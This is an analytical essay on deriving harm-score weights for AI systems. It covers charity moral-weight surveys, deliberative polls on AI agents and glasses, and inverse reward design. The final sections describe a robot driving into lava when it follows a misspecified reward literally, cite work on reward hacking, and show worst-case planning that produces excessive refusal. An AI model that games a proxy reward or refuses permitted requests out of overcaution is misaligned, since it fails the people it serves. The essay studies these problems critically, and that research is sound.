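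GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) converts dollars into its own unit, years of doubled consumption, by dividing by $286, the yearly consumption of a typical person receiving cash transfers. For example, the willingness-to-pay answers valued a young child's life at $40,763, or 143 years of doubled consumption.

| Source of the weights | Death under age 5 | Death at age 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
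| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, programme choice | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

Both methods produced higher values for life than the staff's, and higher values for young children than for older people, but they agreed on little else. In the programme choice, a young child's life was worth 91 transfers of $1,000, with a standard error of 44, so the plausible range is about 5 to 178 transfers. The estimate for Kenya alone was 14.5 transfers. The estimate for Ghana was 201, but its standard error of 1,352 makes it too imprecise to be useful.

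The willingness-to-pay figure depends on the size of the risk that IDinsight chose to ask about, so it is less precise than it looks. If people valued risk in proportion, they would pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk. But respondents who heard first about a reduction of 10 in 1,000 offered only about one and a half times as much as those who heard first about 5 in 1,000. In a pilot with 94 people, the average payment was $117 for a reduction of 1 in 1,000, which implies a value of $117,000 per life, and $254 for a reduction of 30 in 1,000, which implies about $8,500. Only 34 percent of respondents in the main survey knew at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000. IDinsight used 5 in 1,000 because other studies had, which makes its result comparable with theirs but not more accurate.

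The methods' results differ most on age. In a separate set of choices between programmes that saved people of different ages, the model gave adults aged 19 to 40 about a ninth of the weight of a child under five, while willingness to pay gave the two groups almost equal weight. The model gave people over 40 a negative weight, which would make saving them count as a harm. Redfern and colleagues sensibly refuse to read this literally. Many respondents never picked the programme for the older group, however many more lives it saved, but none argued against saving older people. A model that adds up lives cannot express that refusal to trade as a sensible weight.

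### What GiveWell did with the answers

GiveWell changed both of its weights to 100, which is below all four of the survey's figures for the two countries together, though the programme choice in Kenya alone would have given a weight of only about 51 for a young child. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* gave central estimates of $65,906 for young children and $40,721 for everyone else. These equal the simple averages of the two methods' results and would have given weights of about 230 and 142. GiveWell chose round numbers to signal imprecision. It said that other arguments, like the survey, had supported valuing health more highly.

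The choice of weight can decide where money goes. One of GiveWell's questions is whether to double the income of 25 very poor households for a year or to prevent one child's death from malaria. With four people to a household, the cash is worth 100 units. At the old staff weight of 48, the cash is worth about twice as much as preventing the death. At the programme-choice figure of 318, preventing the death is worth about three times as much as the cash, and at 100 the two are equal. But the change had little effect on how GiveWell divided its funds in 2019, because its planned allocations held up under a range of plausible weights.

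A year later GiveWell wanted separate weights for each age, but the original survey was too rough for that. It had given seven- and eight-year-olds far higher values than six- and nine-year-olds for no apparent reason. GiveWell instead polled about 70 of its largest donors and based 60 percent of the age weights on their answers. Another 10 percent came from one staff member's earlier weights, and the remaining 30 percent from the years of life lost with each death, partly as a stand-in for the original survey. The rate between lives and income stayed at about 100. GiveWell (2025) lists weights of 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for people over 80, still scaled to that rate.

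IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the survey with pushing GiveWell to give more to health charities, and suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations. GiveWell's own account supports a smaller claim, that the survey helped to double the weight on young children's lives. GiveWell's staff decided how large the increase should be, and most of the detail by age came from donors.

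### How 38 percent of the answers can decide the result

If respondents still chose saving a child's life over cash transfers after the ordinary choices, the interviewer offered 1,000 transfers and then 10,000, or $10 million in all. About 38 percent refused even that. Another 8 percent chose the cash every time, and 54 percent switched somewhere in between. The first two groups are both never-switchers, but those who always save the child are harder to value because their choices set no upper limit on what the life is worth to them. Someone who always takes the cash values the life at between zero and the lowest price offered, so a wrong guess is off by a few thousand dollars at most.

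To see how this affects an average, suppose that in a community of 100 people, 62 value a child's life at exactly $10,000 and 38 never switch.

| Treatment of the 38 never-switchers | Value of a child's life | Years of doubled consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, counting each at $10 million | $3,806,200 | 13,308 |
| Mean, counting each at $1 million | $386,200 | 1,350 |
| Mean, leaving them out | $10,000 | 35 |
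| Median of all 100 people | $10,000 | 35 |

The first mean is almost ten times the second, although nobody in the community changed their mind. The analyst chose the cap, which accounts for more than 98 percent of both totals. Leaving out the 38 lowers the figure to $10,000, but it ignores the people who care most about the child.

The median matches that figure only because the other 62 people all gave the same answer. If their values ran evenly from $1,000 to $62,000, the mean without the never-switchers would be $31,500, while the median of all 100 people would be $50,500. The median counts a refusal as a high value, but it doesn't depend on how high, so the cap doesn't affect it as long as fewer than half of the people refuse.

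In the real survey, 24 percent of respondents in Kenya and 52 percent in Ghana never gave up the child for cash. The median respondent therefore has a rate within the range offered in Kenya but not in Ghana. The median for the two countries combined is above $30,000, because only 35 percent of the sample either always chose cash (8 percent) or switched at or below that price (about half of those who switched).

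IDinsight estimated its value of 91 transfers with a logit model that used only each person's first three choices. According to the levels Redfern and colleagues list, those choices never offered more than 90 transfers per extra life. The offers of 1,000 and 10,000 transfers identified the never-switchers but did not enter the estimate, so no cap distorts it. But 91 is just above the highest number of transfers per life in the model's data, because so many people chose to save the child at every level offered.

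### The 2025 pilots

GiveWell came to see the treatment of never-switchers as one of the main uncertainties in its weights. In January 2025 it gave IDinsight $299,083, mostly to test whether better questions would help. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025) suggests that people in the earlier survey may not have understood small probabilities and may have said what they thought sounded virtuous.

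IDinsight tried remedies for both, first in interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, and then in larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India. Respondents explained the question back to the interviewer and rated how certain they were. Some heard a "cheap talk" script warning that hypothetical answers often differ from real behaviour, and some had extra time to think. Other versions rewarded respondents for honest answers. One used the Bayesian truth serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Another asked respondents what others would choose.

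None of this made the answers more consistent. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh one more child's life. This is no improvement on 2019, when the share in Kenya was 24 percent (the 38 percent figure combines both countries). The study planned to survey about 100 people in each country, and with a sample of that size the true share could easily be 17 or 33 percent.

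Respondents also refused to trade when the harms were far milder than death. Many would not name any number of cash transfers that outweighed reducing anaemia in children, even though mild anaemia has one of the lowest disability weights. Nearly everyone refused when the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman. These responses suggest that the problem is not confined to a few sacred subjects.

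IDinsight concluded that its 2019 willingness-to-pay protocol remains the best way to value lives against consumption. This is a reasonable practical recommendation, but the method avoids refusals partly by not allowing them. A person who thinks a child's life is beyond price still has a limited income and has to name a finite sum. Before the pilots, GiveWell also doubted that asking again would change much, estimating a 15 percent chance that a full follow-up survey would shift its weight on young children, then 116, by more than half.

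### Why people refuse

An analyst can cap the answers of people who refuse to trade, drop those answers, or treat the refusal as a rule. The right choice depends on what the people meant. Some seem to give saving a child absolute priority over money. A woman in Migori, Kenya, told IDinsight that life "cannot be valued using cash", and others spoke of a religious duty to care for life. In 2025, many again cited moral rules to explain their answers.

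For many people, however, the rule applies only to children. IDinsight's *Ethical reasoning of survey respondents in Ghana and Kenya* describes a farmer in Jirapa, Ghana, whom it calls Attah. He would save a sick child rather than give the family money, but would choose the money if the sick person were an adult. IDinsight's *High Level Results Summary* (2018) reports that in an early pilot, 60 percent of people chose a cash transfer to a single household over saving a 60-year-old. Nearly all of the survey's 685 never-switchers must also have named a finite sum for a medicine to protect their own lives, since 1,791 of the 1,820 respondents did. Limited income explains part of that result, but it still suggests that their refusals depend on whose life is at stake and who pays.

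Other people rejected the scenario. A woman in Jirapa, whom IDinsight calls Patience, preferred mosquito nets to cash because she expected families to waste the money on alcohol and food. Her choice is therefore weak evidence of what money is worth to a family that spends it well. Redfern and colleagues report that similar distrust explained some of the refusals, though they don't say how many. It is unlikely to explain most of them. In a 2018 online survey of Americans, IDinsight replaced the cash with schooling, which can't be spent on alcohol, and the share who always chose to save lives fell only from 30 percent to 29.

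Some people probably also refuse to trade because they want to look decent. In a pilot with 42 Kenyans, 79 percent always chose life when one programme provided medicine for children and the other gave cash. Only 19 percent did so when both programmes saved some lives and gave some cash, so most of the people who refused to trade in the first version did trade in the second. IDinsight thinks this is because the first version makes it plain that taking the cash lets a child die. It also thinks respondents overlooked how small the child's risk of dying was. Americans who answered online, with no interviewer watching, refused less often in the first version than in the second.

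Passing the survey's checks doesn't show that a person understood the questions. IDinsight dropped anyone who picked a programme that was worse in every respect, or who changed their answer when the same choice was repeated, and 88 percent passed both tests. But a person who looks only at the number of lives and ignores the cash will always pass both. There is better evidence against misunderstanding from 2025, when people had to explain the question back and about as many still refused to trade. Ghanaians also refused twice as often as Kenyans even though more of them passed the tests on probability (72 percent, compared with 54 percent of Kenyans), which counts against confusion as the main cause.

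IDinsight has not interpreted such refusals consistently. In another 2018 pilot question, people chose between living in a safer village and a richer one, and 93 percent never switched. IDinsight rejected the method because people routinely accept some danger for income. But when respondents refused to trade in the programme choice, it called this a rational moral view. It had some grounds for treating the two differently, since people could explain their choices between programmes but not their choices between villages. Still, people who can explain a choice may well abandon their reason for it when the case changes.

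The remaining possibility is that these people have an exchange rate above $10 million, which the survey's choices could not distinguish from absolute priority. If they had considered that number, they would value one child's life above doubling the consumption of about 35,000 people for a year. GiveWell accepts that this might be a true preference but calls it an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence, and points out that governments in poor countries would have to behave very differently if it were right. Very few people can have had such a number in mind. The evidence fits a mixture of moral rules about children, distrust of cash and discomfort at being seen to choose money, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

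### Values without an exchange rate

Some philosophers would say the analyst is wrong to look for a number at all. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose someone cannot choose between a career in law and one in music, and an extra $1,000 a year in law doesn't settle the matter. The two careers were not equally good, because if they had been, the extra money would have made law better. Raz also argues that refusing some exchanges is part of valuing certain things, so a person who would sell a friendship at the right price has misunderstood friendship.

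Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that people can still compare options like the two careers. The options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In a harm score, parity would replace a single exchange rate with a range. Someone might think a child's life is better than 50 cash transfers, worse than 50,000, and on a par with any number between 200 and 5,000. A score with a single rate would rank options as better, worse or equal even when this person considers them on a par.

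Neither incommensurability nor parity explains the never-switchers especially well. People who see two options either way should hesitate or choose differently at different times, but the never-switchers chose the child every time, ranking the child above any amount of cash. Raz's point about friendship comes closer, because some respondents clearly thought that naming a price would be wrong. A survey that allows only two answers can't distinguish these views, and IDinsight would have learned more by adding a "neither is better" option than by offering another cash amount.

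Psychologists have also studied refusals to trade. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) describes values that people say no one should trade for anything, especially money. People who hold such values often ignore quantity and consider destroying one species as bad as destroying a hundred. In experiments, Baron and Leshner (2000) found that many people gave up an absolute rule after trying to think of cases in which the benefits would justify breaking it. If the refusals in Ghana and Kenya are like this, they are sincere but not final, and the survey recorded respondents' initial positions.

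The usual reply to all refusals is that anyone who spends a budget has to use some exchange rate. GiveWell argues that anyone who gives to one charity and not another is already using moral weights, whether or not they think about them. This is largely true of the decision-maker. A funder who pays for cash transfers while a programme that saves a child for $5,000 is short of money has acted as if a child's life were worth no more than $5,000 in transfers. If the same funder pays $20,000 to save a child elsewhere, the two decisions conflict, and writing the weights down would have shown this.

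But the reply proves less than it seems to. Each decision sets only an upper or a lower limit on the rate. A funder could also follow absolute priority by paying to save children until no such programme needs money, and only then handing out cash. In practice that funder would never hand out any cash, which many people will find a strong objection, but the policy isn't contradictory. And GiveWell's spending implies a rate for GiveWell, not for a woman in Migori who was asked about it.

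Absolute priority causes a bigger problem when a harm score covers risks. If no amount of benefit can outweigh a death, a system has to refuse every request whose answer carries any chance of one, including a request for driving directions. Hardly anyone wants that, and the people who refused $10 million probably don't either. A designer can respect their refusal better with a safety floor, a limit that no community setting can lower, than with an enormous weight. To set that limit, the designer has to know which cases people meant to rule out, and offering them more and more cash doesn't reveal this. IDinsight now suggests that respondents deliberate over such questions together.

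## Deliberative polling and weights formed after discussion

Most people asked for an exchange rate between two harms are considering the matter for the first time. Deliberative polling gives a random sample of people time to learn and talk before they answer. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if it could consider it under good conditions. The method usually produces ratings of policies and the share of people who support each one. To get tradeoff weights, organisers have to add questions to the standard version.

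### The procedure

The organisers draw a random sample of the population and give it a questionnaire before sending out any briefing material. Participants then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with differing views has checked the briefing for balance. The organisers randomly assign participants to small groups, where trained moderators take them through the arguments. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Nobody votes or tries to reach a consensus. At the end, everyone privately answers the first questionnaire again. Ideally, a control group answers both questionnaires without taking part, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

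The random sample matters because volunteers are unrepresentative. Fishkin argues in *Strategies of Public Consultation* that consultations open to everyone attract people with strong opinions and can be swamped by organised groups. The Moral Machine's self-selected players are an example of the first problem.

The case for discussion starts from what Fishkin and others call rational ignorance. Few people have a reason to study an issue when their opinion is one among millions and changes nothing. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, ordinary polls record surface impressions of headlines from people who have had little reason to confront tradeoffs. In a group of a dozen, each opinion counts for more, so learning about the issue is worth the effort. A considered judgment formed after hearing the other side should then have a better claim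 to guide policy than a first reaction.

This argument is strongest where discussion corrects mistakes. For example, most respondents in Ghana and Kenya at first misjudged which of two risks was larger. Someone who valued a medicine based on that mistake would presumably want to change their answer. The argument is weaker where discussion changes what people care about, because it then needs a further reason to prefer their later values to their earlier ones.

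*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which people who only received information hardly changed their opinions, so a leaflet may not replace a weekend of discussion, even though it is cheaper. The effect of discussion depends on the issue. In a randomised trial described by the research network J-PAL, participants discussed an airport expansion that the local press had covered heavily and a plan for sharing tax revenue that it had covered less. Discussion changed opinions much more on revenue sharing. Exchange rates between AI harms are even less familiar, so discussion could greatly change the rates people give.

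### How much opinions change, and for how long

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues ran America in One Room, one of the best-documented deliberative polls. They brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 and used another 844 as a control group. In groups of about 13, participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the discussions.

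Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, while Democratic opposition to the proposal rose from 58 to 75 percent. Both parties moved in the same direction, but Republicans moved further, so the gap between their average ratings shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33. The parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most, though the gap on a Green New Deal grew slightly, from 4.59 to 4.98. The control group hardly changed.

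The party averages, compared with the control group, are better evidence that discussion changed opinions than the figures for people with extreme opinions. Republicans who had rated the refugee proposal 10 gave it an average of 6.49 after the weekend. But people at the top of a scale can only stay there or move down, so some of them would have given a lower rating when asked again, even without the discussion.

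*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports the participants' answers to the same questions ten months later. The researchers averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
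| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About 29 percent of the shift on immigration remained, as did less than a fifth of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Nearly all of the shift on health care remained, but it had been small to begin with. After the researchers accounted for changes in the control group, the long-term effects on opinion appeared to disappear.

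*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* argues that fading effects do not undermine deliberative polling as a form of consultation, because the poll is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh, before they return to their usual friends and news. This is a fair defence of a poll that informs a single decision, but it is less convincing for a harm score that stays in force for years, because the score would keep applying weights that even the people who supplied them may no longer hold. A community would have to decide in advance that it wants its considered judgments to bind it even after they fade.

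The weekend seemed to have a lasting effect on how participants intended to vote. A year later, 59.5 percent intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent in the control group. The researchers attribute the difference to greater political engagement, but a designer can't learn anything about the weights from engagement.

### Whether discussion gives people a shared dimension

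Discussion might also help people agree on what they disagree about. Suppose an AI system could refuse all questions about drug doses, answer them with warnings, or answer them freely. If everyone sees these settings as running from strict to permissive, each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. Someone who ranks both extremes above the middle setting does not have single-peaked preferences. When everyone does, majority votes cannot form a cycle in which every setting loses to another.

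In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested this with data from several deliberative polls and found that participants' rankings came closer to fitting a single dimension after discussion. The increase was greater on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Ingham (2013) sees neither a good theoretical reason nor solid evidence to believe that deliberation prevents voting paradoxes.

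Even if List and colleagues are right, people can share a dimension without sharing an exchange rate. The two people in the fasting example could agree that the settings run from strict to permissive and still choose different ones, because they disagree about how bad a hospital stay is compared with a headache. Discussion of this kind could make it easier to settle on one setting, but it would not supply the weights for a harm score.

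### Deliberative forums on AI

Meta has held several deliberative polls with Stanford. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to *Science and Technology* by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab. In October 2024, Meta and Stanford asked how AI agents should interact with users, and later forums explored this question further.

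 Agents, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) explains, perform actions on a user's behalf.

The most recent forum with full published results took place in November 2025 and concerned AI glasses, which can record and interpret what their wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 319 people from across the United States took part by video. Software moderated the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people to talk and stepping in when someone was uncivil. Participants rated proposals from 0 to 10.

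| Proposal | Average rating, before and after | Support, before and after | Don't know or no answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 3.12, 2.35 | 18.2%, 16.0% | 13.3%, 3.9% |
| Glasses choose what to record but ask permission first | 5.57, 5.61 | 41.3%, 46.0% | 14.9%, 4.4% |
| Glasses record only when the user directs them | 7.95, 8.59 | 72.5%, 85.5% | 10.0%, 1.9% |
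| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 6.53, 7.83 | 62.7%, 80.4% | 6.7%, 1.7% |
| No rules for use in public | 4.24, 3.20 | 35.8%, 24.3% | 8.3%, 0.4% |

Some of the change in the support column comes from people who began without an opinion. Support for glasses that ask permission rose by almost five points, but the average rating stayed the same. Among people who gave an opinion, 48 percent supported the proposal both times. The changes on user control and workplace rules are more substantial, because the average ratings rose too. A control group also completed both questionnaires, but the report compares the two groups only before the event, so it is unclear how much of any change came from the discussion.

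These ratings show that a deliberative poll reveals little about exchange rates. After the discussion, support for the five proposals about who should set rules for public use added up to 175 percent, so many people supported more than one, and they did not have to say which they would give up. Participants also rated sharing financial data in return for help with investments or a tax return. Those from cities rated this 4.47 on average and rural participants 3.13, but the question didn't specify how much data they would share or how much the help would save them.

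A second forum that month covered AI agents and involved Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the forum's 503 participants from the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Participants were in effect trading risk against control, but the published findings do not include a rate for this tradeoff.

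There is little evidence that the companies changed anything as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls public consultation an important step toward understanding what people expect, but names no product or policy that the forum changed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another poll, which the lab ran in October 2025 with 202 participants nationally and 52 from Colorado. It covered the proposals in Colorado's AI law, not the settings of any company's system.

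### Objections to the method

Critics worry that discussion makes groups more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls this the law of group polarization, argues that members of a group that leans one way hear mostly arguments for that side and shift further to keep up with one another. Fishkin and colleagues reply that balanced briefings and randomly mixed groups supply arguments on both sides, while private questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. The America in One Room results support this reply, since Democrats and Republicans mostly moved closer together.

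The results of the AI glasses forum are less reassuring. Participants rated 27 proposals about what the glasses should record and who should set the rules. Twelve of the average ratings changed significantly, and ten of those moved further from the midpoint. Either group polarisation or good arguments that made people surer of sensible opinions would produce this pattern. Results for each small group could help to distinguish these explanations. Polarisation should move groups that started on opposite sides of the midpoint further apart, whereas good arguments should move most groups in the same direction.

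In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no routine or strong tendency for groups to polarise, become more alike or move toward the opinions of their more privileged members. Siu, who also worked on America in One Room, found that more skilled or higher-status participants did not have more influence when the discussion was well structured. Much of this evidence comes from people who run deliberative polls, so independent replications would make it more persuasive.

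Whoever writes the briefing influences participants in a way moderators cannot remove, because the briefing determines which proposals and arguments people consider. The advisory committee is only a partial safeguard. The share of people who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples from the Meta forums of 2023 to 2025. Participants may have learned about uses they hadn't known, or the materials may have leaned toward the sponsor's view. Organisers could test for such a lean by giving randomly chosen groups briefings from different committees and comparing their answers.

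Participants mostly trust the moderators. In America in One Room, more than 90 percent strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. In the AI glasses forum, 20 percent agreed that the software had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The two questions are not quite comparable, and people can only report influence they notice. Still, a fifth is large enough to investigate before using such software to set weights.

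Small samples limit how precisely a forum can measure opinion. The margin of error for a support figure near 50 percent is about 5.5 points with 319 people and about 14 points with 52. The true margins are probably wider, because members of a small group hear the same arguments, so their answers are not independent. Larger forums with human moderators are expensive, and *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* explores automated moderation as a way to include many more people.

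More participants would also help with an objection from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, which the same paper discusses. If deliberation changes the participants' opinions, many people who didn't take part will disagree with the result and may not feel represented by it. This is a serious problem for a harm score meant to express a community's values. Discussion seems more useful the more it changes the weights, but larger changes also make the weights less like those the rest of the community would give.

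### Getting weights from a deliberative poll

The simplest addition is a discrete choice experiment before and after the discussion, with the control group completing both. The analyst should compare exchange rates rather than coefficients, because discussion may make people answer more consistently, which enlarges every coefficient without changing any tradeoff.

If each of the 319 participants in the AI glasses forum had made eight choices, the total would have been 2,552. That could be enough to estimate average tradeoff rates between a few harms, but not each person's rates.

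Organisers could also ask participants to divide a fixed budget. In *Choosing Healthplans All Together*, an exercise that researchers in the United States developed for health insurance, people spend a limited number of markers on different benefits, first alone, then in groups, then alone again. Unlike a rating scale, the budget forces them to give something up. But each benefit takes a set number of markers, so choosing one over another shows only which they prefer given those numbers. Organisers would have to vary the numbers to find the rate at which people switch.

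Health researchers have compared answers before and after discussion in small studies. Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999) met twice with each of ten groups of patients in York, England, 60 people in all. About half initially wanted to give smokers, heavy drinkers and illegal drug users lower priority for treatment, and many of them dropped this view after discussion. Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2006) measured numerical weights. Fifteen members of the public valued 41 descriptions of ill health by stating what risk of death they would accept to avoid each one, then discussed their answers and could revise them. They made only 16 revisions, and the group's averages hardly changed.

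Discussion had a much larger effect in York, perhaps because the patients there were reconsidering a moral judgment about who deserves care, while Stein's participants were valuing states of health. Weights for AI harms involve both kinds of judgment. The groups in both studies were too small to show how far a community's weights would move.

Neither study tested whether weights formed in discussion are more stable when people are asked again. Testing this would require asking the same questions again weeks or months later, with a comparison group that had answered without any discussion. America in One Room had a later round and a control group, but it measured policy ratings rather than weights, and most of those ratings moved back toward their levels before the discussion.

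## Inverse reward design and stated weights as evidence

People state tradeoff weights with particular cases in mind, but a system that uses those weights will encounter other cases. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) therefore treats the weights someone writes down as evidence about what they meant. The weights show what the person wanted in the cases they considered, but leave open what they would want in other cases.

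"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, which is a harm score with the sign reversed that the robot tries to maximise. Her test area has no lava, and her function includes no penalty for it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive into lava if that is the shortest way. But a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the test area, so the missing penalty is not evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava.

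### The formula

Let w* be the person's true weights and w̃ the weights they state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people are more likely to state weights that work well, judged by their true weights, in the cases they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ(w̃))

Here φ(w̃) lists the outcomes expected in those cases if the system acts on the stated weights, such as the number of people helped and the number of headaches. The true value of those outcomes is w*·φ(w̃), the sum of each outcome multiplied by its true weight. The parameter β measures how good the person is at choosing weights. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose weights that lead to the highest true value.

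Bayes' rule reverses the direction of the inference:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w*·φ(w̃)) / Z(w*)

The prior, P(w*), is the probability the analyst assigned to each possible set of true weights before hearing the person's answer. The result is the posterior, the probability of each set after hearing it. The normalising term Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β · w*·φ(w′)) over every set of weights w′ that the person could have stated.

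This sum is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many possible w′, and working out how the system would behave under each one means solving a planning problem. Each candidate for w* also needs its own total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first samples a limited number of alternative weights. The second sums over possible behaviours instead of possible statements, as if the person had demonstrated the desired behaviour β times.

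### A harm that never came up

Suppose a community is setting weights for a health assistant. Each person helped counts as 1, and the community must decide how much to subtract for a day of headache and for a hospital stay. It tries headache weights of 0.25, 1 and 4 on two requests. Answering either request helps 10 people, but answering request A causes 5 headaches and answering request B causes 20. Refusing a request scores zero.

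With a weight of 0.25 the assistant answers both requests, with a weight of 1 it answers only A, and with a weight of 4 it refuses both. The community chooses 1. Neither request could put anyone in hospital, so nobody thinks about hospital stays, and the weight on them remains zero.

The table shows what the analyst can infer if β is 0.2 and the three headache weights were equally probable beforehand.

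| True headache weight | Value of answering both | Value of answering only A | Value of refusing both | Probability of stating 1 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.75 | 8.75 | 0 | 26% | 25% |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 | −80 | −10 | 0 | 12% | 11% |

If the true weight is 1, for example, the probability of stating 1 is e¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹ + e⁰), or 67 percent. Without the denominator, Z, the posterior would put 67 percent on a true weight of 0.25, because every answer scores higher when headaches hardly matter.

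Now suppose the analyst thought that the true weight of a hospital stay was equally likely to be 10, 100 or 1,000. None of the values in the table depends on that weight, so the community's statement is equally probable whichever is right, and each still has a probability of one third. The posterior is exactly as wide as the prior. (This requires the prior to treat the two weights as independent. If the analyst believed that people who mind headaches also mind hospital stays, the headache answer would shift both.)

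### Acting on the spread

Suppose answering a new request would help 400 people and put one in hospital. An assistant that takes the stated weights literally answers, because it subtracts nothing for the hospital stay. The true value of answering is 390, 300 or −600, depending on whether a hospital stay has a weight of 10, 100 or 1,000.

The average of these is 30, so an assistant that maximises expected value also answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging throws away the uncertainty the method estimated, since it gives the same decisions as treating the average weight (370 here) as certain. Their planner instead scores each option using the plausible weight that gives it the worst result. The worst case for answering is −600, so the cautious assistant refuses.

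This decision depends on the largest weight in the prior. If the analyst had stopped at 300 instead of 1,000, the cautious assistant would have answered. The community never gave an opinion on this, so the analyst effectively set the weight, much as the choice of cap set the average for people who would never trade a child's life for cash.

The decision also depends on which option counts as zero. If the analyst measures everything relative to answering, then answering scores zero and refusing scores −390, −300 or 600. The worst case for refusing is −390, so the same cautious rule now favors answering. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several reference points. In their tests, the best was the average outcome in the cases the designer had considered. For a safety system, the choice of reference point determines whether it refuses or answers when the evidence is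 unclear.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot moves toward a target. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map added 5 percent lava. In the simple version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. A robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided the lava, while one that followed the stated reward literally often entered it.

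In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square and had no indicator for lava. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a direct function of those measurements. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was misled because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it used a weighted sum of the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels. The researchers chose the stated rewards themselves instead of asking other people to design them, so the results show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold, but not that people state weights in the way the formula assumes.

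Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid good surprises. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. A health assistant that planned this way would assign the lowest plausible value to any benefit that nobody had considered. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly trains a system against a set of plausible rewards, but includes only those that correlate well enough with the true one. A narrower set reduces excessive caution, provided that it still contains the true weights.

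### How it differs from learning from behaviour or labels

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest published application used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travellers trade time against things like safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust show that much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning uses the same logit formula as economists' choice models, and that both fields have the problem that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

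Inverse reward design uses a set of weights that someone wrote down as evidence. This suits AI harms better than relying on observed choices, since people make millions of trips but hardly ever have to choose between defamation and child harm. SafetyAnalyst instead fits weights to safety labels, which gives a single number for each category, even one that the labels barely constrain, with no warning that the number is unreliable. Inverse reward design would give that category a wide range of possible weights.

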